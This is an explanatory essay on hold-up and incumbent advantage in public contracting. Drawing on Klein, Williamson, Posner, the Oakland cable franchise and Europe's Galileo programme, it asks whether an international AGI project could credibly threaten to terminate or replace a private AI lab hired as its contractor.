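# Hold-up and incumbent advantage when a contractor holds specific assets: can a public project credibly threaten to terminate an AI lab?

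## What does it mean for a private AI lab to be the contractor of a public project?

A contractor is a firm that works for a buyer under an agreement that sets the task, the payment and how either side may leave. Governments have hired contractors for decades to build fighter aircraft and satellites and to run nuclear laboratories. Several recent proposals would also use a contractor for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. A group of states would set up a joint public body (the project) to fund and direct the development of these systems, and a private company that already builds them (the lab) would do the work.

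The states would keep the right to terminate the lab's contract and the right to recompete it. Termination ends the contract early, whether or not the contractor is at fault. Recompetition opens the work to new bids while the incumbent, the current contractor, is still doing it. Both rights matter more here than they would inside a government department, because a buyer that hires a company cannot dismiss the company's managers or reassign its engineers. The buyer can give instructions, pay or withhold payment, and ultimately stop using the company.

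Hiring a private lab for a public project, which is still only a proposal, would fall between leaving the lab alone and taking it over. American labs remain private and largely supervise themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. There is also pressure toward government control. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of AI drew public attention to the question of when a government would decide that a lab is too important to stay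 in private hands.

### Three versions of the arrangement

The most concrete proposal, which comes with a draft treaty, is the "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the international organisation that states founded to establish and own a global satellite communications system (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). It bought its satellites from American manufacturers such as Hughes Aircraft.

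In MacAskill's plan, the project would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The project would own the intellectual property in its work, including the resulting models. It would also own its data centres, half of them in the United States, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. If the technology allowed, it would encrypt the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founding members. The project would not own the lab itself, so the company would keep its researchers and presumably whatever software and methods it had before it signed.

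The voting rules affect how easily the project could replace its contractor. Under the draft treaty, choosing the lab is a "major decision" that needs two thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52% and the other founding members 15% between them, so the United States could block any choice, and all the founders voting together would only narrowly reach two thirds. The list of major decisions does not include dropping a lab. Read literally, the draft would let the United States end a contract alone by simple majority but require a supermajority to hire the successor, which would weaken the threat of replacement. Members would also agree to stop frontier training outside the project except with its approval, which could make it hard for the losing bidders to keep up. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026)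 presents the whole body of work as closer to work in progress than to finished research.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) models an AI project on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, the weapons programme that produced the F-35. The United States led that programme, allies shared the cost in return for graded access, and Lockheed Martin was the single lead contractor, with subcontractors from the participating countries. Belfield concedes that the programme became notorious for overruns. A similar AI project would buy chips jointly, build a computing cluster and bring in chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers as partners. The American government would mainly broker the deal, secure land, permits and energy, and handle security.

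Belfield favors partnership because a few large companies hold almost all of the chips, talent, data and energy that frontier training needs. Buying those companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and expropriation would meet strong legal and political opposition. The companies would therefore have to join willingly, and Belfield thinks they would join only if they could profit from the result. This would put them in a firmer position than they would have under MacAskill's plan, in which the project owns the models and needs a supermajority to pass the commercial rights to anyone else.

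*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report on a forecasting workshop run by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines the contractor's role in its "private contractor" scenario. The scenario involves one government instead of several, but the structure is the same. A single lab voluntarily signs a contract and does the whole job in-house. The government decides when development starts and stops, and it acquires the final model and can deploy it as it chooses. It doesn't have to take part in daily technical decisions, and the lab may keep a copy of the model.

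The workshop's eleven participants, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, considered the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035, they put the chance that it comes from a single private contractor at 9% on average. They gave 14% to a government-led consortium of labs and 4% to a government laboratory. These estimates are very uncertain, and the average 90% interval for a government-led project of any kind ran from 11% to 61%. Four participants gave the government laboratory a lower chance because such laboratories are far behind industry in computing and especially in talent. One pointed out that if the government picked a single contractor, that company could then hire people away from the others, which would help the project but leave the government with fewer alternative contractors afterwards.

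### Who owns the equipment

Private companies already run advanced research sites for the US government. The Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and a private-sector partner operates it under an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). When the operator's contract ends, the land, buildings and supercomputers stay, and a new operator can take over.

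The other pattern is a contractor that owns its assets. The buyer pays for what the company produces with its own plant, and the company keeps the plant when the contract ends. A frontier lab hired as it stands fits this pattern, because it built up its assets before any public project existed. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, likens these companies to heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid capacity, gas turbines and enormous computing power. They don't own all of that computing power, however. Belfield notes that frontier AI companies have entered partnerships with the big cloud providers to get it, so a project that hired a lab might depend on a cloud provider with which it had no contract.

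A project could try to convert the second pattern into the first by buying its own data centres, as both MacAskill and Belfield envisage. That would take time. Belfield expects other customers to have ordered the leading generation of chips while the states were still planning, so the project would have to commit to buying the next generation. Until those chips arrived, companies would own the machines able to do the work. The project would also still need researchers. A state could instead start by building a new institution. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre, which is a private organisation in long-term partnership with a sponsoring agency. The centre would still have to recruit scientists, and the workshop's doubts about government laboratories would probably apply to it as well.

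A supplier's ownership of its assets becomes a problem for the customer when those assets are specific, meaning they are worth much less in any use outside the present relationship. An office-cleaning company owns its equipment, but its customers needn't worry because another company could take over the work within days. Determining which of a lab's assets are specific, and which a successor could take over, is a large, separate question.

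### The printing press

An asset's quasi-rent is what it earns in its present use above what it would earn in its next best use. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the classic worked example. A owns a printing press and installs it to print for a publisher, B. A second publisher, C, could also use the press where it stands, but would pay less.

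| Item | Dollars per day |
|---|---|
| Price B has agreed to pay A | 5,500 |
| Operating costs, which A pays | 1,500 |
| Cost of the press itself, spread over its life | 4,000 |
| What the press would earn if A moved it elsewhere | 1,000 |
| Most that C would pay for printing at the same site | 3,500 |

At the agreed price A exactly breaks even, since 5,500 covers the 1,500 of operating costs and the 4,000 for the press. But once A has installed the press, the 4,000 is spent whether or not B keeps its word. What matters to A from then on is how B's money compares with the alternatives:

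- Quasi-rent: 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = 3,000 dollars a day.
- The part of it that B can extract: 5,500 − 3,500 = 2,000 dollars a day.

If B says the newspaper business is bad and offers 4,000 dollars a day instead of 5,500, A would keep 2,500 after operating costs, far short of what the press cost. But printing for C would leave A with only 2,000, and moving the press would leave 1,000, so A does best to accept. B could push the price down almost to 3,500 before A walked away. Without C, A would stay until the price fell to 2,500, so B could take the whole 3,000. Having C as an alternative therefore protects 1,000 dollars a day of A's income, even if A never prints for C. (The paper at one point has the press running for as little as 1,500, which seems to leave out the 1,000 it could earn elsewhere.)

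B's manoeuvre is hold-up, which means using the other side's dependence to extract better terms after the contract has begun. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, traces the potential for hold-up to investments that fit one particular trading partner. A can also hold up B, and Klein and colleagues suspect that this case is more realistic. A daily newspaper that misses an edition loses heavily at once. If no other press is available at short notice, A can demand more than 5,500, perhaps by alleging breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs, which B would find hard to disprove in court. A's threat to pull out the press is believable even though it is illegal, because B would suffer the damage long before a court ruled. The paper gives no figure for how much A could extract, but the limit is roughly what B would lose before another press could take over.

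Time pressure is therefore a large part of what makes a project dependent on its contractor. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not. Printing a book is less urgent, and a press anywhere in the country can do it. A public project whose leaders believed they were in a race would be closer to the newspaper publisher's position, because they could less easily wait for another lab to take over the work.

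This dependence can arise even if many press owners compete for B's business at the start. It appears once one of them has installed a machine that is costly to move or replace. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the fundamental transformation. Having several capable AI labs to choose from on the day of the award is therefore weaker protection than it looks.

If the lab is the press owner and the project is the publisher, either could hold up the other. Belfield describes the security that would be needed against hostile states: windowless secure rooms, intrusive vetting, and limits on foreign travel and personal devices. A lab that rebuilt itself to meet those requirements would have spent heavily on something few commercial customers would pay for, and the project could then press it for a lower price. The lab's managers, in turn, could ask the project for more money or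 for other concessions, such as a looser schedule of safety tests or more freedom in deployment. They might report that a test the project wanted would delay training by four months, and officials without their own engineers would have trouble telling whether that was true.

Klein and colleagues offer two remedies for hold-up, common ownership or a long-term contract. Common ownership would mean absorbing the lab, which hiring a contractor is meant to avoid. Even then, if the specific asset is an employee's skill, the project could not secure it by buying the equipment. A long-term contract can be enforced through the courts, but this is slow and requires the contract to foresee every dispute. The prospect of lost business can also enforce the contract, since a supplier that exploits its customer may lose that customer.

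The project can take business away from the lab by terminating its contract or recompeting it. These powers are easy to write into the contract, but they restrain the lab only if its managers think the states would use them. The managers would know as well as anyone what the states stood to lose by dismissing the lab, so they may doubt the threat.

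## How does competition for a contract turn into dependence on the winner?

A public buyer that worries about depending on one supplier usually starts with a competition. If several labs want the contract, the project can use their rivalry to get better terms when it makes the award, and again when the contract runs out. Economists debated how far this works in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly for electricity and cable television. Some hoped bidding could entirely replace the regulation of monopolies. Williamson's idea of the fundamental transformation grew out of the reply to them.

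### The case for bidding

Some services cost least when a single company provides them. Two competing water companies, for example, would have to dig up every street twice. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. The usual view in the 1960s was that the government had to regulate the company's prices to stop it from charging a monopolist's price.

In "Why Regulate Utilities?" (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Even if only one company can supply the market efficiently, any number can compete for the right to do it. If enough of them bid without colluding, and the government gives the franchise (the right to supply) to whoever offers the lowest price per unit, that price should end up close to cost. The companies have to bid a price rather than a lump sum, because a company that wins by paying the city the most has bought the monopoly and will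 charge its customers monopoly prices. Crocker and Masten (1996), in "Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited", trace the idea to Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 wanted companies to compete to supply a whole city with water at so many pence a week per house.

Demsetz's example was the manufacture of car licence plates. Owners must buy plates every year, and each plate gets cheaper as the number made goes up, so one manufacturer should make them all. The state holds an annual auction, and the winner earns little more than its costs. Demsetz left out long-lived equipment and uncertainty about the future as "irrelevant complications". He thought both were manageable because a successor could take over the old supplier's trunk lines, and companies outside the utilities sign long-term contracts without a regulator's help.

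The legal scholar Richard Posner turned the argument into a policy for cable television. In *Cable Television*, Posner (1970) recommended trying out several kinds of franchise. In *The Appropriate Scope of Regulation in the Cable Television Industry*, Posner (1972) was more confident and thought only limited regulation was justified. Cities would hold an open season in which cable companies signed up future customers at stated prices and levels of service, and the company with the most guaranteed revenue would get the franchise. Franchises would be short, so a city could repeat the competition every few years instead of having to foresee decades of change.

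A cable network outlasts a short franchise, though, so a challenger who has to build a new network seems bound to lose to the incumbent. Posner had two answers, which Williamson (1985) quotes at length in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. First, an incumbent that had lost its franchise would rather sell its network than have a successor build another beside it. Second, the city could write a clause into the franchise requiring the incumbent to sell its plant at original cost less depreciation if the successor wanted it. Posner acknowledged that contracts might prove a costly solution and, as Crocker and Masten note, called this an unstudied empirical question.

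A project would be relying on roughly Posner's scheme if it hired a lab for a few years, kept the right to put the work out to bid again, and expected a successor to take over the computing clusters.

### How the competition disappears

Williamson's reply appeared in 1976, in the same journal as Posner's article, and became chapter 13 of the 1985 book. The economist Victor Goldberg made a parallel case the same year. Williamson's argument starts from the fact that nobody can write a contract that sets a price and a duty for every possible future. The reason is what Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. People intend to act rationally, but their foresight and ability to calculate are limited. Every complex contract is therefore incomplete, as Williamson (2009) writes in *Transaction Cost Economics*, a later summary of the theory.

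When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, someone has to decide what to do. If the two sides had promised at the outset to do whatever maximizes their joint profit and then share the gain, each would have a reason to misstate its own costs and profits, because the other side knows them less well and an arbitrator can't check them cheaply. Williamson calls this opportunism, meaning self-interest pursued with guile. The problem arises even if only some suppliers behave this way, as long as the buyer can't reliably identify them beforehand.

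Incompleteness also makes the first competition less informative than Demsetz supposed. Williamson imagines three bidders who all promise the same reliability. One plans to install high-performance equipment, a second to keep backup machines ready, and a third to spend heavily on maintenance staff. Perhaps only one plan will work, and the buyer may not be able to tell which. A project choosing among labs would find this even harder, because the labs would be promising safety and capability in systems that nobody had yet built, and the project could infer little about either from a low price.

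A long contract gives the supplier years in which to exploit the gaps. A short one looks like the remedy. The parties need to plan only a little way ahead, and a supplier that expects to bid again soon has a reason to behave well. Williamson grants both advantages, but says that they depend on bidding parity, a situation in which neither the incumbent nor a challenger starts the recompetition with an advantage. The fundamental transformation removes parity by steps:

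1. Several qualified companies bid, and the buyer chooses one on competitive terms.
2. The winner invests in equipment suited to this buyer. Its staff learn the work by doing it, and the two organisations develop a shared shorthand.
3. The contract expires, or something happens that it didn't provide for. The companies that lost the first time have made none of these investments, so moving to one of them would throw away value that the existing pair has built up.
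4. Buyer and incumbent both know this. They bargain over how to divide that value, with no equally good third party to set the price.

This last condition is small-numbers bargaining, in which each side has few or no alternative partners. A company may hold a contract for decades without this condition arising. Williamson points out that a company with ordinary assets keeps the work only because it continues to match the offers of qualified rivals. A long tenure therefore doesn't prove that the buyer depends on the company. How often incumbents win is a separate, statistical question.

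Crocker and Masten list four kinds of investment that can tie two parties together, and add timing as something that can create or worsen the problem:

- Physical specificity: tools or machines designed for one customer.
- Site specificity: a plant built next to the customer to save on transport.
- Human specificity: skills and knowledge that are valuable only in dealing with the other party.
- Dedicated assets: ordinary capacity bought to serve one large customer, which would stand idle if that customer left. A coal mine that expands for a single power company is an example.
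- Temporal specificity: the need for delivery at a particular moment, as with the daily newspaper that can't wait for another press.

The computing cluster in MacAskill's plan would be several times larger than any commercial customer would pay for. If the lab owned it, the cluster would be a dedicated asset. Its chips would be standard, but the lab would have trouble finding another user for all of them at once.

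Changing the contract's length doesn't remove the difficulty. Crocker and Masten note that a shorter contract frees the parties sooner from terms that no longer fit, but also makes them negotiate more often while locked in to each other. Williamson adds that people who have dealt with each other for years may come to trust one another, and that some will refuse to exploit the letter of a contract against its spirit. The familiarity that makes a supplier hard to replace can therefore also make it less inclined to take advantage of the buyer. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

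### What is a used network worth?

Posner proposed a resale clause to put rival bidders on equal terms with the incumbent by letting the successor buy the incumbent's plant. Williamson objected that the two parties would have to agree on a price and would have very different prices in mind.

Suppose a cable company spends $100 million on a network that will last twenty years, and its franchise expires after ten (the figures are invented). At that point, the network's original cost less depreciation is $50 million, but it might bring only $5 million if it were dug up and sold. The clause obliges the incumbent to sell at $50 million but doesn't oblige the successor to buy at that price, so the successor will offer close to $5 million. The incumbent will hold out for much more, knowing that the successor would otherwise have to spend $100 million on a new network. There is no competing buyer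 or seller to narrow the gap, and Williamson expects costly haggling and lawsuits over the $45 million in between.

Even the upper figure is open to dispute. If the incumbent owns its equipment supplier, or takes kickbacks from one, it can inflate the purchase price. It can also book ordinary wages as installation costs. Padding of 20% would raise the depreciated price in the example from $50 million to $60 million. Claiming that the network will last thirty years instead of twenty would raise it to $67 million even without padding. Inflation is another source of dispute, because the original cost may be far below the replacement cost. An auditor can limit the abuse, but the incumbent has the records and the challenger must prove them wrong.

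The challenger also has to name the price it will charge customers before it knows what the network will cost, because in Posner's scheme the new company wins the franchise first and negotiates for the network afterwards. In the example, its main expense could be anything from $5 million to $50 million when it bids. Williamson considers asking every bidder to state a value for the network along with its price for the service, but finds that the two numbers aren't independent, because a company that expects to charge customers a high price can afford to pay more for the network.

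Los Angeles tried to settle such matters in advance. Its franchise ordinance gave the city the right to buy a utility's property, or find a buyer for it, when the franchise expired. The price was actual cost less depreciation, with an allowance for obsolescence and nothing for goodwill or earning power. If the city and the company disagreed, each would appoint an arbitrator, those two would choose a third, and the panel would have three months to decide. If the company refused to appoint an arbitrator, a judge would do so. These provisions answer some of Williamson's objections, but they require the kind of apparatus Posner had hoped to avoid, including accountants, engineers and arbitrators.

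Ordinary regulation has an advantage here because a regulated company's earnings depend on both the official value of its plant and the rate of return the regulator allows. If the regulator undervalues the plant, the company can ask for a higher rate, and the two sides can correct mistakes at the next review. A departing franchise holder gets one chance to be paid, so it has more reason to fight over the valuation.

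### The people who run it

Neither Demsetz nor Posner discussed what employees know. Williamson gives four reasons why an experienced workforce may outperform an equally qualified new one: its members know the quirks of particular machines, have found small ways to make the work more efficient, have adjusted to one another as a team, and share a private language for passing on information. Replacing them all at once would lose these advantages, at least for a time.

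The incumbent company has an advantage only if its workers treat it differently from a new owner. The knowledge belongs to the workers, who could in principle sell it to either owner on the same terms, or demand the same high price from both. Williamson conjectures that they do treat the two differently. Much of what keeps people in a job is informal, such as an understanding about who will get promoted or how the firm will treat someone who makes a mistake. Employees can rely on such understandings with managers they know. A newcomer has to put more of them in writing or pay people extra to take the risk, which raises its costs and makes its bid less attractive.

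Williamson also asks why employees with this much bargaining power wouldn't already have used all of it against the current owner, which would leave the incumbent with labour no cheaper than anyone else's. He suggests that managers and worker representatives reach an accommodation in which staff don't demand everything they could get, and the owner protects their jobs and perks in return. An outsider has no such accommodation with the staff. This is plausible, but *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* argues for the effect without measuring it. The size of the advantage will depend on how attached employees are to their employer, which a buyer could try to find out before signing.

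Incumbents may also use politics to avoid the contest. By 1983 the US Senate had passed a bill that would have given the original cable operator a "substantial preference" at renewal. A company that has spent years working with the officials who award franchises is well placed to ask for such favors.

### When repeated bidding works

According to Williamson, competition turns into dependence only when contracts are incomplete, parties are opportunistic and assets are specific. With a complete contract, the parties would have nothing to bargain over. If everyone could be trusted to report honestly, a general promise to share gains fairly would cover whatever the contract left out. And if the assets were just as useful elsewhere, a challenger could compete with the incumbent on equal terms.

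Demsetz's licence plates don't meet the condition on assets. The machines that cut, stamp and paint the plates can do other metalwork, so a manufacturer that loses the annual contract can use them for other jobs. The new winner can adapt its own machines at little cost, so nobody has to value anyone else's plant. Trucks and aircraft are similar because they have an active second-hand market and can be moved to wherever there is work. Williamson supported deregulating trucking and thought franchise bidding might suit local airlines and perhaps the post, provided the government owned the terminals and post offices. A project that owned its data centres would likewise avoid a dispute over their value, but would still have the problem of the staff.

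The problem also shrinks if equipment wears out at about the time the contract ends. Posner and Williamson agree that this would be wasteful for cables and pipes. AI chips come closer to it because they go out of date quickly. That would make it harder for the parties to agree on what a used cluster was worth, but after a few years they would have less value to dispute.

Companies that expect the winner to have an advantage later may offer to work below cost in the first round, which is known as buying in. In theory, competition should push these offers down until the expected profit over all the rounds is zero, leaving the buyer no worse off in the end. Williamson argues that bidders won't pay the full value of the later advantage because it is uncertain. The buyer may change the terms of later rounds in ways that make the incumbent's experience worthless. Prices that start below cost and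 later rise to whatever the nearest rival would charge also give customers the wrong signals about how much to use. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later modelled how far a buyer should tilt the second competition to correct for the incumbent's lead. In a public project, a discount in the first contract also doesn't compensate the states if the lab later demands weaker oversight instead of money.

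### Oakland's cable franchise

Williamson tested the argument against the records of Oakland, California. In 1969 the city council passed an ordinance for a cable television franchise that gave the city strong powers on paper. The city could terminate the franchise for non-compliance after thirty days' notice and a public hearing, or buy the system at the cost of reproducing it. It could also inspect the company's records and property, and fine the company $750 for each day construction ran late.

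Officials spent ten months talking to cable companies and community groups before they invited bids in April 1970. Companies had to name a monthly price for a basic service, System A, with twelve television channels and FM radio. The invitation also called for a more advanced System B, but left its contents vague and its price for later. Three of the bids were:

| Bidder | Monthly price for System A |
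|---|---|
| Focus Cable | $1.70 |
| Cablecom-General | $3.48 |
| TelePrompTer | $5.95 |

Focus was the only local bidder and represented an ethnic minority, which counted in its favor, but it lacked money and experience because its large partner had just withdrawn. Two weeks after the bids, TelePrompTer offered to finance Focus under an agreement that would let TelePrompTer acquire 80% of the shares for $8,000. The city awarded Focus the franchise in November 1970. TelePrompTer, the highest of the three bidders, thus gained control of Focus, the lowest, and agreed to deliver System A for less than 30% of its own original bid.

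TelePrompTer presumably expected to make its money on System B. In March 1971 Focus asked for $4.45 a month for it, and the city agreed the next day, with no competing offer to compare it with. By November 1974, 93% of subscribers were taking both systems at $6.15 a month, and few wanted only the system the city had auctioned.

Construction fell behind, costs rose and fewer households subscribed than Focus had expected. Focus had originally estimated that the whole system would cost $11.8 million. It now estimated $21.4 million, while the city's staff calculated $18.7 million. The staff suspected that Focus had overstated its equipment costs, which would have been easy because it bought equipment from TelePrompTer, but they had no proof. Focus asked the city to relax the terms, and the staff considered whether to insist on the original contract, negotiate, terminate and invite other companies,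 or terminate and run the system publicly.

They recommended negotiation. Holding Focus to the contract would take enormous effort with a "recalcitrant operator" and might end in court. Other companies, they thought, would offer little more than the federal minimum, which was less than Focus still proposed to deliver. They rejected public ownership on philosophical and financial grounds. The council then accepted most of what Focus wanted:

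| Term | Original franchise | Settlement of 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Cables | Two | One in use; more capacity only once it could earn 10% a year |
| Completion | December 1973 | Postponed |
| Fine for delay | $750 a day until completion | $250 a day for a limited period, $36,000 in all |
| Extra System A outlet, per month | $0.34 | $1.70 |

The city also got a minimum annual fee $25,000 higher. The full fine would have been at least twenty times larger than the one Focus paid, and might have bankrupted the company halfway through the work.

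Williamson gives two kinds of reasons why the city didn't use its right to replace the operator. First, replacement would have interrupted service, led to a legal fight over the value of a half-built network, and lost whatever the operator's staff had learned. The city's own staff knew little about cable and had to hire a consultant even to check the signal quality. Second, city officials would have gained nothing personally if a new operator did better, and dismissing the old one would have amounted to admitting a mistake. They evidently didn't ask other experienced operators for bids, possibly because a second failure would have been more embarrassing than the first.

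Both parts of this explanation are largely Williamson's inference. In their memorandum, the staff objected to other companies because of the service they would offer, and their warning about effort and a court case concerned holding Focus to the original contract, not replacing it. They may have been right that every alternative was worse. Oakland is also a single case, and Williamson concedes that it had more trouble than most cities. The dispute arose in the middle of a fifteen-year franchise, so it shows how hard it was to remove an operator before its term was up, but not directly how a challenger would have fared at renewal. Williamson also gives too little weight to the fact that TelePrompTer, an obvious candidate to take over as one of the country's largest and best-qualified cable companies, already controlled Focus.

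### Few bidders from the start

In the standard account, a buyer has many possible suppliers before the award and one afterwards. In frontier AI, it would have few even before the award. MacAskill's plan mentions three companies as examples. Europe's Galileo programme is a useful comparison because bargaining there broke down before the public side had signed the contract.

Galileo is Europe's counterpart to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. In 2002 the European Union's member states agreed to have a private company deploy and operate it under a concession, a type of franchise in which the company recovers its investment from users or public payments. Private funding was to cover at least two thirds of the deployment cost. A new public body, the Galileo Joint Undertaking, ran the competition for the concession.

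The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) describes how three preselected groups of companies became a single bidder. One group withdrew in the summer of 2004. In February 2005 the Joint Undertaking couldn't choose between the other two, and in May they proposed to merge and make a single bid. The Joint Undertaking agreed in June, on certain conditions and in the hope of better value for money. But the public side had never worked out what the system would cost if bought in the ordinary way. Without that figure or a rival bid, the auditors concluded, the procedure had lost any competitive element.

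Governments then quarrelled over which companies should belong to the merged group and where its control centres and headquarters should go, which blocked the talks until December 2005. The auditors attributed €103 million in extra development costs to the delay and the deal that ended it. Negotiations proper began in January 2006 and by November had produced a non-binding outline of terms. European Sources Online's *Galileo public-private partnership crashes to earth* reported that the eight companies still had no integrated structure in March 2007, when transport ministers gave them an ultimatum that expired on 10 May. According to Satellite Today's *EC Calls For Public Control, Funding Of Galileo Development* (2007), they missed the deadline for setting up a joint company, and within a week the Commission called for governments to pay for everything. The European Commission (2007) saw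 no sign of progress in the negotiations and warned that the impasse put the schedule and budget at risk.

The merged group was in a strong position because nobody else was bidding, so the public side had no one to turn to when the talks went badly. The specific investments in Williamson's account can't explain that strength, because the group hadn't built anything under the concession. The merger was only part of the reason for the collapse. GPS signals are free, which made it hard to see where Galileo's revenue would come from. The companies were also reluctant to take responsibility for the European Space Agency's design or for accidents the system might cause. The auditors blame poor preparation as well. Even before the merger, the two bids had contained no firm prices and so many conditions that the Joint Undertaking couldn't compare them.

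Dependence also arose in the development work, which the space agency was paying for separately. In 2000 Europe's leading space companies formed a joint venture to act as the main contractor. The auditors found that the agency had no choice but to place several contracts with it. Serious delays and overruns followed. The agency blamed these partly on the joint venture's choice of subcontractors, which was based on the industry's self-imposed division of work rather than on cost or speed. In December 2007 the agency decided to take over as main contractor. It expected to spend €350 million on the new industrial arrangements and another €194 million on its own costs.

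The European Union could leave the concession talks because it could pay for the system from its own budget. It then divided the purchase into six parts, including satellites, launches and ground control, and invited companies to compete for each. The estimated cost of deployment had meanwhile risen from €2.15 billion to €3.4 billion, though the change of method was only one of several possible reasons.

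The most direct parallel for an AI project is a government-led consortium of labs, which the forecasters in the 2025 workshop thought more likely than a single contractor. A consortium would bring more of the available talent and computing power into the project at once, but it would also turn potential replacements into partners of the incumbent, as happened with TelePrompTer in Oakland and with the two Galileo bidders. If every capable lab joined, the project would have the right to recompete the work, but no capable lab outside the consortium could bid.

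With a single contractor, the losing labs would be better placed in one respect than a cable company that had lost a franchise, because they would go on training frontier models for their own customers and so learn much of what the incumbent was learning. That would keep the next competition closer to parity than Williamson's theory suggests, at least for skills that aren't peculiar to the project. MacAskill's draft treaty would remove much of this protection, because its member states would ban unapproved training outside the project. A lab that lost the first competition could then enter the second years out of practice.

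## When is a threat to end a contract believable?

Even if another capable lab exists, the project may not want to use it. Suppose the incumbent refuses to run a safety test, and the project answers that it will end the contract unless the lab runs it. Whether this works depends on one comparison by the project and another by the lab:

- The threat is credible if the project, faced with a refusal, would gain more by replacing the lab than by giving in.
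- The threat is effective if termination would cost the lab more than complying would.

A threat to terminate works only if the lab believes it and would mind losing the contract. A lab with a booming commercial business may believe the threat and still refuse, because it wouldn't much mind the loss. A lab that termination would ruin may also refuse, because it is sure the project is bluffing.

The idea of a credible threat comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he pointed out that people sometimes threaten only what they would do anyway, as when a shop warns that it will cut its prices if a competitor does. At other times they threaten something that would hurt themselves, as when a union threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The union has no reason to want the strike, even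 after the employer refuses, and gains only if the employer believes the threat and pays. A public project that threatens to dismiss a lab it badly needs is in the same position as the union.

Schelling suggests making a threat believable by changing one's own incentives where the other side can see it. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 could make an enforceable bet with a third person and forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would then rather lose the house than pay $17,000, and the seller would know it. Such arrangements are weaker than they look, because the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. A treaty clause requiring the project to terminate the contract after a specified breach would have a similar weakness if the signatory states could waive it.

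In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) share Schelling's doubts about how often people can bind themselves. They write that a bargainer can dismiss an ultimatum as "mere bombast" unless the other side would gain by acting on it. They therefore allow only plans that each side would still want to follow at every later point in the bargaining, including right after a threat has failed. Game theorists call this requirement subgame perfection.

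Economists have studied the effectiveness of termination threats mostly in other settings, such as franchising. Klein (1995), in *The economics of franchise contracts*, considers a chain that can't write everything it wants from its franchisees, such as energetic selling, into an enforceable contract. The chain can instead let each franchisee earn more than it would elsewhere, monitor its performance, and terminate it for poor work. Klein defines W₁ as the extra profit a franchisee can make by underperforming until the chain finds out and terminates it, and W₂ as the premium it would earn in future by doing what the chain wants. Both are present values, and the franchisee performs if W₂ ≥ W₁.

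For a lab, W₁ might be the researchers' time it saves by skimping on safety tests until an inspector notices. Closer inspection lowers W₁, and a more generous contract raises W₂. The lab must also expect the project to keep paying the premium. In Klein's model, the chain's promise to pay is believable if operating without franchisees would cost it more than the premium does. A project that depends heavily on its lab would easily meet this condition, but that dependence also makes its threat to leave hard to believe.

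Klein also cites evidence that many franchise systems have queues of people waiting to join. A chain with a queue can easily replace a bad outlet, so it can concentrate on making termination hurt the franchisee. A project that has hired a frontier lab can't assume it could replace the lab as easily.

### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. They ignore discounting, so a gain in the fifth year counts as much as one today.

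A contract has five years left. The lab delivers work worth 10 a year to the project, which pays 6 for it. The project's surplus is 4 a year, or 20 in all. The lab's profit over the five years is 5, and it could earn 4 by using its people and machines for something else.

If the project terminates the contract, it gets nothing and pays nothing for a year while a successor prepares. The successor then delivers work worth 9 a year for the same payment of 6, which gives the project 3 a year for four years. Switching costs 3. Replacement is therefore worth 4 × 3 − 3 = 9 to the project, compared with 20 if nothing changes. The lab can demand up to 20 − 9 = 11 extra before the project would do better by terminating. Spread over five years, that would raise the price from 6 to 8.2 a year.

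The 11 is the project's switching cost, meaning everything it loses by moving to another supplier. It falls if the project already owns the model weights and computing clusters, or if a second lab is already doing some of the work:

| | Lab owns weights and clusters | Project owns them | Second lab already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before the successor delivers | 1 year | 3 months | None |
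| Successor's work, value per year | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Surplus lost during the gap | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from weaker work afterwards | 4 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| Cost of the move itself | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Most the lab can demand | 11 | 6.75 | 3 |
| What replacement is worth to the project | 9 | 13.25 | 17 |

The table leaves out what the project would have to pay for the clusters or for the second lab. In the middle column, most of the remaining switching cost comes from the successor's weaker work, because owning the machines and weights shortens the gap but doesn't make the successor's researchers better.

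The same numbers apply when the lab wants something other than money. Suppose the lab wants to skip a safety test, and the project thinks this would do it 6 worth of harm. If the lab owns everything, the project would accept the harm, because replacing the lab would cost it 11. If the project owned the weights and clusters, it would still accept the harm, but just barely. It would prefer to replace the lab only if a second lab were already running.

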